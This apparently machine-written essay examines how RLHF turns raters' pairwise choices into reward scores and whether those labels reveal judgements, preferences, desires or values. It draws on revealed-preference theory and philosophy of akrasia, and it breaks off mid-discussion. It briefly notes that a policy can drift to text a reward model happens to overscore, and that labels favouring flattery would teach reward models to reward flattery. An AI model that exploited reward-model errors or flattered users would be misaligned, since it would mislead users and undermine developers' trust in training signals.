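# What human pairwise preference judgements reveal about underlying desires and values

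## How a comparison between two responses becomes a reward score

A pairwise preference judgement is a person's answer to which of two things is better. Psychologists have collected such answers for about a century, economists have built theories of choice on similar data, and AI developers now use them to train chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The developers show people two responses to the same request, record which one each person picks, and adjust the chatbot so that it produces more responses of the kind people pick. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Researchers took it up partly in the hope of getting something like human values into machines, and developers often say that it captures human preferences. Whether that description is accurate depends a good deal on how developers use people's choices to train the chatbot.

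### One comparison

A language model begins as a program that continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B before any further training. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model added the name George W. Bush and then continued with text about faith-based charities, online gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3, a version of Llama with extra training, gave the name and the dates of both terms and stopped. Most people can see which answer is better, but writing a formula for "better" that covers every possible request is much harder, so developers ask people to compare responses.

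The standard method comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors as raters to judge the model's responses. Before comparing responses, the raters wrote sample answers, and the team trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate them.

One of the paper's sample prompts asks for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career. Suppose the model produces response A, which lists five short, practical steps, and response B, which lists five vaguer ones in a warmer tone. The rater did not write the prompt and cannot ask the user what has gone wrong at work, so the rater has to guess what the user wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that this guess may be wrong.

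The rater also follows written instructions. In its published instructions for final evaluations, OpenAI asked raters to look for responses that are helpful, truthful and harmless, and to rank truth and harmlessness above helpfulness for most tasks. For borderline cases, it suggested asking which response they would rather get from a customer assistant. While collecting the training data, however, OpenAI had told raters to put helpfulness first. If A were more useful but contained a serious factual mistake, a conscientious rater could pick A under the training instructions and B under the evaluation instructions without changing their mind about either response.

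If the rater picks A, the team stores a label recording that A was preferred to B for this prompt. InstructGPT's raters ranked between four and nine responses at a time, and the team split each ranking into pairs, so four responses gave six labels and nine gave 36. Other companies have used finer scales. Anthropic's early interface had eight points, from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other, but Lambert notes in *Preference Data* that the researchers still reduced each answer to a binary label before training. Lambert adds that the chosen response only has to beat the alternative on the screen, so both may be wrong.

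### From labels to scores

The next step is to train a reward model. This is usually a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it takes in a prompt and a response and puts out a single number, the reward or score. Nobody tells the reward model what number A deserves. Developers train it to predict the labels, and for that they need a rule that connects two scores with the chance that a rater picks one response over the other. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model:

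P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the two scores, and the gap between them is r_A − r_B. The formula gives A a 50% chance of being preferred when the gap is 0, about 73% when it is 1, and about 88% when it is 2. The gap is the log odds, the natural logarithm of A's chance divided by B's, so each extra point multiplies the odds in favour of A by about 2.7. The formula can hold only if people's answers follow certain patterns, and whether a wide gap means a strong preference is a separate question.

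The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so scores of 3 and 2 give 73%, and so do scores of 103 and 102. Adding a different amount for each prompt, such as 50 to the score of every response to the career question and 7 to the score of every response to a question about cooking, also leaves every prediction unchanged. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) treats two sets of scores as equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt, and shows that equivalent scores lead to the same best language model. The ambiguity is therefore harmless for an engineer. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores until the raters' own sample answers averaged zero. The ambiguity matters more to anyone who wants to read the scores as a record of what people value, because the comparisons don't determine the score at which a response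 becomes good, or whether the career advice was better than the cooking advice.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. For each label, one takes the probability that the model gave to the response the rater actually chose, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

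The loss is about 0.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the other, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 2.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points lower. The training program adjusts the network in small steps to reduce the average loss over many labels.

If 100 raters compared A with B and 73 of them picked A, the loss on those labels would be lowest at a score gap of almost exactly 1. But if a pair has only one label, the loss keeps shrinking however wide the gap gets. The gap stays moderate mostly because the same network has to score thousands of other pairs, and in some that look similar the raters made the opposite choice. Developers also stop training early, often after one pass through the data. A gap of 1 between two pieces of career advice may therefore largely reflect how other people judged other responses.

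Ouyang and colleagues tested how well their reward models predict raters' choices by splitting the raters into five groups and leaving one group out of training. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by raters whose labels they had trained on, and 69.6% of the choices made by raters in the group left out. This accuracy is decent, given that the raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

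### From scores to a chatbot

In the last stage the language model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. InstructGPT went through about 31,000 prompts in this stage with no human labels at all. The quantity to maximise is, on average,

r(response) − β × log(p_new / p_start)

where p_new is the probability that the model in training gives to the response, p_start is the probability the starting model gave to it, and β is a number the developers choose. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Without it the language model could wander off to strange text that the reward model happens to score highly, because a reward model is reliable only for responses like the ones raters saw.

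This stage can make a model almost always give a response that only a modest majority prefers. Rafailov and colleagues give the solution to the maximisation: the best model multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(r/β), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give A or B, and A's reward is higher by 1, which corresponds to a 73% majority for A. With β at 0.1, the best model is about 22,000 times likelier to give A than B, even though 27% of people would pick B.

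Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's responses to those of the GPT-3 model of the same size in 85% of comparisons. This is good evidence that the procedure produces responses raters prefer, though the evaluation relied on raters' choices, just as the reward model's training did.

Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, makes the same Bradley–Terry assumption but needs no separate reward model. It scores a response as β × log(p_new / p_start), so developers can train the language model directly on the labels with the same loss.

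### Where the formula came from

The mathematics for turning comparisons into scores goes back at least to 1927, when the American psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone published a law of comparative judgement. He supposed that a stimulus, such as a weight held in the hand, produces a sensation that varies a little from moment to moment, so a person will sometimes judge the lighter of two weights to be the heavier. The more often people confuse two stimuli, the closer together the two must lie on the scale of sensation. Thurstone soon applied the method to attitudes, which have no physical scale to check the results against.

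Thurstone's version used the bell curve. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a version with the logistic curve, which gives nearly the same probabilities and is easier to work with. The mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the same form in 1959 from the axiom, roughly stated, that the odds of choosing A over B do not depend on the other options available. In the 1970s the economist Daniel McFadden applied models of this family to decisions such as whether to travel to work by car or by public transport. The curve hardly changed, but researchers used the scale to measure first sensation, then attitude, then the usefulness of an option to the person choosing it. A good fit to the curve alone cannot show which of these a set of scores measures.

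Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied the formula to deep neural networks. Raters watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and usually answered within three to five seconds. The team used about an hour of these answers to train a simulated robot to do a backflip. They compared their scores to chess players' Elo ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win.

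In that experiment, raters could mark two clips as impossible to compare, but the team left those answers out of the data, so they did not affect the reward model. The team also assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability that a rater prefers the higher-scoring clip at 95%, however far apart the scores are. Many of the tasks, unlike giving career advice, had a known true score, which the researchers hid from the learning program and could use afterwards to check what it had learned.

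### Human comparisons in 2026

RLHF is now used alongside other training methods. Lambert divides the training that comes after a model has learned to continue text into three parts. Instruction tuning gets the model to answer questions reliably, preference tuning uses comparisons between responses, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards covers tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics. Developers fall back on comparisons when there is no right answer. Lambert illustrates this in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish.

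AI models also now do much of the comparing that people used to do. In *Lecture 7*, Lambert calls AI feedback the eventual default and puts the cost of a human comparison at $1 to $10 or more per prompt, against less than a cent for an AI one. An AI judge's labels are less direct evidence of anyone's preferences, since someone first has to show that the judge picks what people would pick. The leading companies still use human comparisons and regard them as a competitive advantage, but nobody outside those companies knows what share of the comparisons come from people. Human comparisons are also used to rank finished models. Arena, a site where visitors vote between anonymous responses, reached annualised revenue of about $100 million in 2026 after it began selling such tests to businesses.

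### The chain from label to value

Ouyang and colleagues write that their procedure fits the model to the "stated preferences" of a specific group, mostly their raters and researchers, and not to broader human values. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, also regard a reward model as a target for optimisation and not as an accurate picture of human values. They list assumptions that RLHF inherited, including that human preferences exist and that all of them can be measured.

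Other papers use looser vocabulary. Christiano and colleagues, in a single sentence, call the learned reward both a predictor of preferences and a "latent factor explaining the human's judgments". The word "value" is also ambiguous. Lambert observes in *The Nature of Preferences* that it can mean an estimate of future reward or a moral principle, and papers on RLHF do not always distinguish the two.

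Four inferences separate the label on the career advice from a claim about anybody's values, and each needs its own support. High agreement among raters, for example, may support the inference from label to judgement without supporting the other three.

A judgement is a belief that one option is better by some standard. To infer a judgement from the label, one has to assume that the rater read both responses, understood the instructions and had an opinion. A tired rater who clicks on the shorter response leaves the same label as a rater who judged that response to be better.

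A preference is a rater's own attitude that ranks one option above another. A rater may judge A to be better advice by OpenAI's standard and still prefer to get B if they had the same trouble at work. Their judgement therefore reveals their preference only if something connects the standard in the instructions with their own ranking.

Inferring desire takes a further step, because a desire disposes a person to bring something about. Someone can rank A above B and want neither, and a rater may mainly want to finish the queue of prompts. The useful evidence of desire would be what people seek out or do when nobody has asked them to compare two options.

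Finally, a person's values are what they think is worth wanting and would give as a reason for a preference. After a bad day, the user might strongly want B's soothing tone but also think that being soothed has kept them in the wrong job for ten years.

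## Judging, preferring and desiring: what a rater's verdict expresses

A student asks a chatbot for its opinion of an essay arguing that schools should start later in the morning. The essay is weak because it gives no evidence for its central claim about teenagers and sleep, and its last paragraph digresses into homework. Response A calls the essay persuasive and well organised. Response B points out both problems and explains how to fix them. A rater with forty more pairs to judge that afternoon picks B.

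Economists and philosophers disagree about what it means to say that a rater preferred B. Some hold that a preference is a pattern of choice, others that it is a mental state close to desire, and others that it is an overall verdict on which option is better. The disagreement seldom matters in ordinary life, because a diner who orders the soup usually wants it and thinks it's the best thing on the menu, but it matters for raters because they don't receive what they pick.

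### Preference as choice

The economist Paul Samuelson wanted to rid economics of utility, the quantity that consumers supposedly maximise, because nobody knew how to measure it. In 1938 he set out to derive the theory of consumer demand from observable choices alone, provided they met certain conditions of consistency. For example, someone who buys X when they could have afforded Y should not buy Y on another day when they could have afforded X. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) recounts how Hendrik Houthakker completed this work in 1950 by showing that consumers who meet such conditions behave as if they were maximising a utility function. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct the function from a finite list of choices. Economists now fit a function to observed choices and use it to predict others, which is roughly what developers do with a reward model.

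Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, separate the claim that choices are an economist's only evidence from the claim that preferences are nothing more than patterns of choice. One can accept the first claim and reject the second, just as archaeologists use broken pots as evidence of how people lived. Only the second, stronger claim is an account of what a preference is.

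The best argument for the stronger claim starts from how little we know about why people choose. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, points out that people act from habit, impulse and a sense of obligation as well as after careful thought, and that psychologists agree on little except that how people decide varies with the circumstances. An economist who treats preference as choice can study all these people, as well as rats and pigeons, with the same mathematics. Treating preference as choice appeals to AI developers for a similar reason, since nobody has time to find out why each rater picked each response.

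The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen criticised this approach in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) and again in *Rational Fools* (1977), which distinguishes sympathy from commitment. Understanding Society's *Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012) quotes his example. If knowing that other people are being tortured makes you sick, you feel sympathy. If it doesn't make you feel any worse, but you think torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, you have a commitment. People who act from commitment may knowingly choose what is worse for themselves, so an observer can't infer their welfare from their choices.

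Sen also thought that economists asked too much of a single ranking. *Sen on Economic Rationality* (Philosophy, et cetera, 2006) reprints a passage in which he complains that they expect it to reflect a person's interests, represent their welfare, summarise their idea of what should be done and describe their actual choices. He proposed a richer structure that includes rankings of rankings. A rater could then rank responses by how pleasant they are to read, rank them separately by how honest they are, and also hold that the honesty ranking should guide their work.

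Dietrich and List discuss another of Sen's cases, in which a polite dinner guest is offered a large, a medium and a small apple and takes the medium one. When only the medium and the small apple are left, the guest takes the small one. At home, the same person always takes the largest. No ranking of apples by size fits these choices, yet the guest is reasonable. An observer who saw only the choices could not tell whether the guest was following a rule of politeness, seeking approval or acting on some more complicated taste, though asking the guest would help a good deal.

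Beck raises two further objections. First, choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. If Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi believing it is avocado cream, anyone who concludes that Sam likes wasabi will make bad predictions. Second, if a preference is just a choice, "she chose it because she preferred it" explains nothing.

Thoma's *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) answers the objection from belief with what she calls a limited mentalism. On this view, economists have to describe the options as the person sees them, so Sam chose what looked like avocado cream, but they can still treat the preference itself as behaviour. Vredenburgh's *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences* (2020) answers the objection about explanation by arguing that a good explanation need not cite a cause, since showing that a choice fits a wider pattern can also explain it.

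Both replies seem to me defensible for economics.

They also show how little a developer can learn from the choice account. If the options have to appear as the rater sees them, the rater chose between marking A as better and marking B as better, not between receiving A and receiving B. The rater did so for pay, under written instructions, and perhaps in the belief that the company checks the answers. On the choice account, the label does show a preference, but only for marking B in those conditions. To learn which response the rater would choose to receive, the developer would have to watch the rater choose feedback on the rater's own essay.

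### Preference as a state close to desire

Dietrich and List argue that preferences are real mental states that motivate action, whereas beliefs represent how things are. On their view, playing this motivating role is at least a good sign that something is a mental state of this kind, whatever brain processes underlie it.

Dietrich and List argue by analogy with the natural sciences. Physicists provisionally accept that the things their best theories refer to exist, and the standard theory of particle physics included the Higgs boson long before anyone detected one. The best theories of economic decision-making refer to preferences and beliefs, so if economics is a normal science, economists should provisionally accept that these exist too. This is a good reason to think that people have preferences behind their choices, but it doesn't show how to work out which preference lies behind a particular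 choice. Dietrich and List stress that several explanations often fit the same behaviour, and they recommend collecting more kinds of evidence, such as what people say about their reasons and what they do in new situations.

Thoma objects that the preferences in economists' models don't much resemble desires. In her example, she drinks coffee one morning but tea the next, when she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. A model in which she simply prefers coffee to tea can't explain both choices. The economist has to describe the options in much more detail, such as coffee on a morning without a meeting, with enough milk in the house and no need to hurry. The desires that explain her behaviour are simpler. She likes the taste of coffee, and she wants to be calm. Thoma concludes that economists should treat the detailed preferences as a record of choices and use them to work out the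 simpler desires.

Beck replies that the desire account can assume as little about psychology as the choice account, because a mental state defined by its role can arise from many processes. This reply addresses the problem of generality but not the problem of detail. Guala, also writing on economics, rejects both accounts and treats preferences as dispositions that depend on beliefs and may have many causes.

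Thoma's point also applies to reward models. A reward score belongs to a specific response to a specific prompt, while a rater explaining their choice would probably mention something simpler, such as a dislike of flattery or a wish to help students. Several such motives can jointly raise or lower a score, and the score doesn't separate them. The rater's strongest motive may not concern the responses. For example, a rater might choose B because they want to keep their job and expect the company to favour B.

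### Preference as an overall verdict

The philosopher Daniel Hausman takes a preference to be a total comparative evaluation. As Thoma summarises the view, a person prefers one option to another if they evaluate it as better, taking every relevant consideration into account. Ranking responses by how clearly they are written gives only a partial evaluation, because a total one also includes whatever else would bear on the person's choice, such as kindness, effort, money and principle.

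The argument for this account is that economists want preferences, together with beliefs, to determine what people choose. Preferences can't do this if they leave out moral commitments that affect a person's choices. A total evaluation includes Sen's commitments as one more consideration in the ranking. But the ranking then no longer shows which considerations determined it, which was part of Sen's complaint.

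Thoma's main objection is that people rarely seem to form such verdicts. She can pour a coffee on a quiet morning because she likes coffee, without ever having compared coffee on quiet mornings with tea before meetings. Hausman himself calls a complete ranking of this kind a "remarkable intellectual achievement". He can reply that economists idealise, as all scientists do, and that the idealisation may be close enough for a short list of familiar options.

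The account also fits raters awkwardly because a careful rater who applies a company's criteria sets other considerations aside. This produces a partial evaluation of the two responses, which matches the rater's preference only if nothing else about the responses matters to them. The rater may also have made a total evaluation, but it would have been about whether to mark A, mark B or stop for the day.

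### Whether judging something better means wanting it

A judgement can be mistaken about the thing judged. If the rater thinks the student's claim about sleep has no evidence, but a footnote cites a good study, the rater is wrong and should reconsider. A student who wants a well-supported essay but has a poorly supported one has made no mistake in wanting it, and it is the essay that needs to change. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit, because beliefs should fit the world, whereas the aim of a desire is to get the world to fit it.

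This difference gives a rough test of how a company understands its labels. A company that checks labels against an answer key is treating them as judgements, which can be right or wrong. If it had asked raters which response they enjoyed more, marking their answers wrong would make little sense. People can want something because of a false belief, as Sam did, but then the mistake is in the belief.

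Whether judging B better entails wanting B depends on what "better" means. A judge at a dog show can name a poodle best in show without wanting to own one. The judge is applying the standards for poodles, which anyone who knows them can do. Most rating works the same way. A rater can see that B is better feedback for a student without caring whether the student, or anyone else, ever gets it.

Judging and desiring are plausibly more closely connected when the judgement is about what to do oneself. Suppose the rater has written an essay and says, "All things considered, B is the feedback I should get." If the rater felt no pull towards B, one might doubt that they meant it. Some philosophers think this kind of judgement always brings some motivation, or does so in anyone who is rational. Others point to exhausted or depressed people who seem to know what would be best without wanting it at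 all.

Even if the closer connection holds, it supports only a modest conclusion. Someone can have some motivation towards B and still want A more, and people sometimes act against their own judgement. The connection also concerns judgements about one's own case, whereas a rater is normally judging feedback on a stranger's essay.

### One rater, five answers

Suppose the rater used to teach writing. She enjoyed reading A more because it was short and cheerful and had nothing to check, but she judges B to be much better feedback. She thinks the company wants B, since its guidelines rank truth above helpfulness. She thinks the student wants A, because the message ended with "I'm really proud of this one". For her own essay she would pick B, at least while she still had time to revise. Her answers are consistent, and the wording of the question determines which one the company gets.

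| Question to the rater | What she has to consider | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which did you enjoy reading more? | Her own reaction | A |
| Which is better feedback on this essay? | The standards of good feedback | B |
| Which best fits company policy? | What the company wants | B |
| Which would this student rather receive? | What the student wants | A |
| Which would you pick for your own essay? | Her own wishes in an imagined situation | B |

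Three of her answers favour B, but for different reasons, so one could easily change without the others. If the company changed its policy to put encouragement first, she would change her answer about policy but not her opinion of the feedback. If she had already handed in her own essay, she might pick A for herself.

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, quotes several real instructions to raters, which vary a good deal in what they ask for. OpenAI's wording, "helpful, truthful, and harmless", counts against A, which calls a weak essay persuasive, but it doesn't specify whose idea of helpfulness the rater should use. DeepMind gave raters rules such as "Do not offer financial advice", so they had to decide whether a response broke the rule, whatever they thought of it. Anthropic's researchers wrote in 2022 that they mostly let raters interpret helpfulness and harmlessness "as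 they see fit", which leaves much more to the rater's own standards.

OpenAI's customer-assistant test for borderline cases also changed the question raters were answering. A rater who used it would judge the easy pairs by the company's criteria and the hard ones by her own wishes, and the two kinds of label look identical in the data.

Coyne argues that many instructions, perhaps most, leave raters unsure what they should report. Some will guess what the company wants and others will apply their own standards, so the data will mix the two. He suggests that this may partly explain why raters often agree so little. This is plausible, since survey researchers have long known that small changes in wording can shift answers considerably. But he offers no experiment that separates confusion about the question from real differences of opinion, and he calls for research on how instructions affect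 raters.

### Three jobs a rater might have

Coyne's main proposal is that developers should decide what raters are for. He distinguishes three possibilities, which he calls extension, evidence and authority.

Under extension, raters should pick what the designers would pick in cases the designers have no time to look at, and the designers can overrule any choice they disagree with. InstructGPT is the clearest example. Its researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences", answered raters' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room, and used agreement with their own labels to select raters, with a soft cut-off of 75%.

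When raters provide evidence, they tell the designers something the designers don't know. This may be a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is correct, or what a community believes or prefers. Coyne puts Anthropic's 2022 work in this category because the researchers did not select raters for agreement and hoped to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd. He also puts DeepMind's rules in this category, which is more debatable. Whether a response offers financial advice is a question of fact, but DeepMind chose the rule, so its raters were arguably also extending the company's judgement.

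If raters have authority, they decide what the system should do, somewhat as a legislature or jury would. Their decision gives the designers a reason to follow it even if the designers think it mistaken. Coyne doesn't believe that a lone contractor has this authority. A group might have it if its members were a random or representative sample of the public and the company agreed to be bound by their decisions. His examples include jury learning, a 2022 method in which developers explicitly choose which groups of raters determine a system's answer, and in what proportions.

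The three roles call for different responses to disagreement. Suppose 100 raters compare the two replies to the student, and 70 pick B.

- If the raters are extending the designers' judgement, the 30 who picked A made a mistake, provided that the designers would pick B. If the designers would pick A, the 70 made the mistake. The size of the majority doesn't matter, and a company may reasonably drop raters who keep getting it wrong.
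- If they are giving evidence about a fact, such as whether B's criticisms are accurate, disagreement means that somebody is wrong, and more raters can help. If each of 11 raters has a 70% chance of being right, independently of the others, the majority will be right about 92% of the time. The calculation fails if the raters share a bias, such as a weakness for confident prose.
- If they are giving evidence about what people prefer, the split is the finding. Recording only that B won would throw away what the company wanted to know, and removing the 30 would falsify it.
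- If they are exercising authority, the company needs a fair way to settle the matter. Majority rule is the obvious candidate, but a minority that loses every time may have a legitimate complaint.

Ordinary reward modelling ignores these differences. Training on all 100 labels pulls the gap between the scores towards 0.85, the log odds of a 70% majority, whatever the raters were asked to do. If the team first replaces the 100 labels with a single majority label for B, training widens the gap and the 70–30 split is lost. That might be sensible for a question of fact, but it would be a poor way to estimate how many people prefer B.

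Some combinations of roles make no sense. A company can't treat raters as independent representatives of the public and also dismiss them for disagreeing with its staff. Coyne warns that if it advertises the result as the public's decision, it may appear to have passed on responsibility that it has kept. But a rater can coherently extend the designers' judgement and think about the user too, and has to do both if the designers want the chatbot to give users whatever they prefer.

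Coyne recommends collecting separate labels for each quality that a single comparison mixes together, using whatever method suits that quality. For the student's essay, raters who know about writing could check whether B's criticisms are correct. The company could decide for itself how warm the chatbot should sound. Students could report how much criticism they want. This would cost more, and someone would still have to decide how much each answer counts, as Coyne acknowledges. But it would be much clearer what each label was evidence of.

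In most of these jobs, the label isn't a report of what the rater wants. A rater who extends the designers' judgement reports a belief about what they would pick. Any desire involved is the designers', and she may have misread it. A rater who gives evidence about a fact reports a belief about that fact, and one who estimates what most students want reports a belief about other people's desires. A rater with authority makes a decision. She may base it on what she wants, but she can also decide against her own desires, as a juror does when she votes to acquit a defendant she wants to see in prison.

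The exception is a rater who belongs to a representative sample and answers for herself, so that her own preference is the evidence. If the question is which response she would like to receive, her answer can be a sincere report of desire. But unless the essay is hers, she is still reporting on an imagined situation. The student who wrote it could give more direct evidence by choosing between the two responses with a deadline approaching and a grade at stake.

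## Akrasia: when judgement, desire and choice come apart

Suppose the student who wrote the essay on school starting times receives both responses himself the night before it is due. He thinks "I ought to work from B", but picks A, which calls the essay persuasive. If that describes him correctly, he chose the response he judged worse. Philosophers call this akrasia, or weakness of will, which means acting freely and intentionally against one's own judgement of what is best. They have disagreed since Plato about whether it can happen. If it can't, a free choice always shows what the person judged best, but if it can, anyone who infers judgement from choice, or desire from judgement, will sometimes be wrong.

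In akrasia, a person acts against their judgement of what is best overall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) contrasts this with the case of Julie, who picks a week in Paris over a week in Peoria. She knows that Peoria is better for her finances but thinks Paris is better overall, so her choice isn't puzzling. Likewise, the student isn't akratic if he thinks that, on balance, sleep matters more tonight than the grade.

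### Socrates and Aristotle

In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates argues that nobody continues with one course of action while believing that a better one is open to them. He says most people disagree because they think pleasure can overcome someone who knows better. Socrates replies that what they call being overcome by pleasure is a mistake in judgement. Pleasures close at hand look larger than they are, just as nearby objects do, and a person who could measure them properly would choose correctly. On this account, the student overestimated the pleasure of going to bed happy, so he thought A was better when he picked it.

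In Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle said that Socrates' denial that people act against their better judgement plainly conflicted with how people behave. He accepted that people act against what they know, but asked in what sense they know it. Someone in the grip of a strong desire may have the knowledge without using it, like a drunk man who recites verses without taking in their meaning. Aristotle also distinguished people who deliberate and then fail to stick to their conclusion from impetuous people who never deliberate. An impetuous student comparing two texts would pick A before he had finished reading B. His choice would produce the same comparison label as that of a student who judged B better but picked A, even though he had made no judgement at all.

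### Hare's denial

The English philosopher R. M. Hare revived Socrates' position in *The Language of Morals* (1952). He starts from the idea that a judgement such as "I ought to work from B" is meant to guide conduct, so it must entail an answer to the question "What shall I do?" Hare thinks a description of the world can't answer that question, but a command to oneself, such as "Let me work from B", can. Anyone who accepts the judgement must therefore accept the command, and accepting it sincerely means carrying it out when the time comes, if one is able to. On this view, if the student could have worked from B and didn't, he never sincerely judged that he ought to.

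Hare has two explanations for apparent counterexamples. Some people, like Medea, are psychologically unable to do what they think best because their emotions leave them helpless. Others use "ought" in what he calls an inverted-commas sense, to mean only that most people, or the people whose opinions carry authority, would say they ought. The student who says "I really ought to work from B" may mean that his teacher would want him to.

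If Hare is right, a free choice logically entails that the person judged that option best, and a sincere judgement guarantees motivation to act on it. Sincere comparison labels would then reflect what motivates people, as long as they were judging what they themselves should do.

Few paid raters use "better" to prescribe a choice for themselves. A rater who applies a company's guidelines to a stranger's essay uses the word in something close to Hare's inverted-commas sense, to report what the guidelines count as better. Even Hare's theory, which ties judgement to motivation more tightly than any of its rivals, therefore gives little reason to infer her desires from her labels.

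The usual objection to Hare is that people seem to act against their sincere judgements even when they are not helpless. The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin imagined being served an ice-cream bombe at his college's High Table, cut into one segment per person. He takes two. He may have gone against his principles, but he gives in to temptation calmly, without snatching the ice cream or wolfing it down. It is hard to believe that he couldn't have stopped himself, or that the principles must have been somebody else's.

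Hare thought it would be worse to deny that judgements about what is best have a special connection with action. If they had none, he argued, choosing the option you think is worst would need no more explanation than picking up a stone that isn't the roundest one around. The American philosopher Michael Bratman similarly argues that, on such a view, working out what is best would matter to your decision only if you happened to care about it, just as with working out what is chic. But people find akrasia odd in a way that they don't find unfashionable choices odd. A good theory should explain why people normally act on their judgements about what is best, while allowing for cases like Austin's second helping, where they don't.

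### Davidson's three claims

The American philosopher Donald Davidson tried to provide such a theory in *How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?* (1970). He thought that each of the following claims was true, or close to it:

- **P1.** If someone wants to do X more than Y, and believes they are free to do either, then they will do X if they intentionally do one of the two.
- **P2.** Someone who judges that doing X is better than doing Y wants to do X more than Y.
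- **P3.** People sometimes act akratically.

P2 connects judgement with wanting, and P1 connects wanting with action. Together they seem to rule out P3. If the student judges it better to work from B, then by P2 he wants to work from B more than from A. By P1, if he thinks he is free to use either and intentionally uses one, he will use B, so he can't intentionally use A. Yet Davidson was "absolutely certain" that akratic acts exist, although he thought nobody could prove it.

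Davidson's solution depends on the logical form of the judgements people make while deciding. The student first judges that B is better in light of the grade and that A is better in light of the hour. He can accept both without contradiction because each is relative to one reason, and neither commits him to a view about which is better overall. He then weighs his reasons together and judges that, in light of all of them, B is better. Davidson calls this an all-things-considered judgement and argues that it is still conditional, because it is relative to those reasons. The unconditional judgement is simply that B is better.

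The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the gap with a detective story. Hercule Poirot may notice that all the evidence he has seen points to Colonel Mustard without yet concluding that Mustard did it. The akratic student likewise sees that his reasons, taken together, favour B, but he never concludes that B is the one to use.

This makes the three claims consistent, because P2 applies to unconditional judgements, whereas akratic people act against their all-things-considered ones. As Tenenbaum explains Davidson's view, the akratic person also judges unconditionally in favour of what they do. The student therefore judges that B is better in light of all his reasons, and unconditionally that A is better. He hasn't contradicted himself, but he has broken Davidson's principle of continence, which is to do what one judges best on the basis of all the available relevant reasons. The late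 hour gives him a reason to use A, but by his own standards that reason isn't good enough.

On Davidson's account, a choice shows what someone most wanted and unconditionally judged better, but not which option they thought their reasons supported. One can infer a desire from someone's unconditional judgement, but not from their all-things-considered judgement, which is conditional on their reasons. A rater's verdict looks more like the conditional kind, since she judges that B is better in light of the company's criteria.

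Most later philosophers think that Davidson left out the hardest cases. Bratman describes Sam, who is depressed and well into a bottle of wine although he has to be up early with a clear head. A friend points out that his reasons for stopping are stronger, and asks how he can think it best to drink. Sam answers that he thinks it would be best to stop, but he is drinking anyway. Nothing in the story suggests that Sam, like Poirot, has weighed his reasons without drawing a conclusion. If Bratman's description is accurate, P1 or P2 is false even for unconditional judgements.

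The philosopher Alfred Mele places the problem between judging and wanting, arguing that the strength of a desire can be out of proportion to how highly the person rates its object, for instance because the reward is close. Michael Stocker adds that mood, energy and interest also affect whether people want what they think good. Critics reply that if a desire can drive Sam to drink against his whole judgement, he begins to look like a victim of compulsion, in which case he isn't acting freely and this isn't akrasia. *Resisting 'Weakness of the Will'* (Levy, 2011) reports Mele's answer that a weak-willed person can usually do something at that moment to weaken the desire. Sam could perhaps put the bottle in another room. This seems a reasonable way to tell akrasia from compulsion, though it won't give a clear answer in every case.

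If Sam's kind of clear-eyed akrasia is possible, a person can sincerely judge one option best while wanting another more, and can freely choose against that judgement. The inferences could still be right most of the time, and akrasia is puzzling partly because people so often do what they think best. For a developer, it matters a lot whether the errors are systematic. If users sometimes picked against their judgement at random, the errors would mostly cancel out over thousands of labels. But if they regularly gave in to flattery, more labels would only train the reward model more reliably to score flattery highly.

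### Breaking a resolution

The philosopher Richard Holton thinks the traditional definition of weakness of will describes the wrong failure. Holton (2003), in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, imagines a man who is convinced by all the arguments for giving up meat but keeps eating it. If he cheerfully admits that he has never intended to stop, he is akratic, but few people would call him weak-willed. They would if he had repeatedly vowed to stop and had given in each time. Holton therefore defines weakness of will as the unreasonable revision of a resolution, meaning an intention formed partly to hold out against desires the person expects to have later. The revision has to be unreasonable because some resolutions are silly. Someone who resolves to go without water for two days, just to see what it feels like, shows no weakness by drinking after one.

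A person can also be akratic by keeping a resolution. *The varying rationality of weakness of the will* gives the example of a dieter whose colleague brings in pastries. If the dieter comes to think it best, all things considered, to eat one but sticks to the diet, they have acted against their judgement.

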